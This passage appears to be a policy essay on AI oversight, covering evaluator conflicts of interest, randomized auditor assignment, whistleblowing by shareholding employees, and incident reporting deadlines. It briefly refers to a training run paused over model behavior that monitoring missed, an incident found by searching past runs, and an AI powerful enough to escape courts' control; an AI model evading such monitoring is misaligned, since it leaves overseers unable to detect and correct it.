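METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, it said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. It stands by its conclusions. It took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

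This dependence can make a clean report much less informative. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and an evaluator would find such a flaw 80% of the time and never invents one. If she always publishes what she finds, a clean report raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 83%. If she withholds half of her bad findings for fear of losing access, a clean report raises it to only 63%. A critical report is equally convincing in both cases. Regulators should therefore take METR's criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring very seriously and be more careful with any evaluator's reassurance.

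Changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports much more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluation requires scarcer skills than measuring factory pollution, so a government might struggle to find enough qualified evaluators to assign, but it could still collect the fees and pay the evaluators itself.

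Employees have a similar conflict of interest because many own shares in their company. A safety engineer who reports a dangerous flaw may delay a product and make herself and her friends poorer. Anonymity protects her job but not the value of her shares. However, a company can keep a flaw secret only if everyone who knows about it stays silent, so a whistleblower system needs just one person willing to speak. An employee who speaks despite owning shares is also more believable because she is acting against her own financial interest.

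### Decisions that need no view of intentions

Even a fully independent evaluator mostly learns what a model does and how a company works. She can find that a model helps people make weapons without learning whether the chief executive cares, though many decisions don't require knowing that.

- **Whether to allow a release.** A regulator needs to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. A sincere executive's dangerous model is still dangerous.
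- **Whether a company reported an incident on time.** If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery to tell Australia, it would have been at least 26 days late, whatever the reason.
- **Whether to resume a paused training run.** Outsiders can test whether the monitoring now catches the behavior that caused the pause.
- **Who should pay for an accident.** A law can make the developer pay for the damage even if everyone there meant well.

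A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it searched records of billions of past runs. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring. SB 53 already gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents to California, but its definition of those incidents probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare case. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

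A board can also dismiss a chief executive because her reports are repeatedly wrong, without deciding whether she lied. But someone has to judge her intentions when she asks for trust on something nobody can check or undo, such as what she would do with an AI system powerful enough to put her beyond the control of courts and directors.
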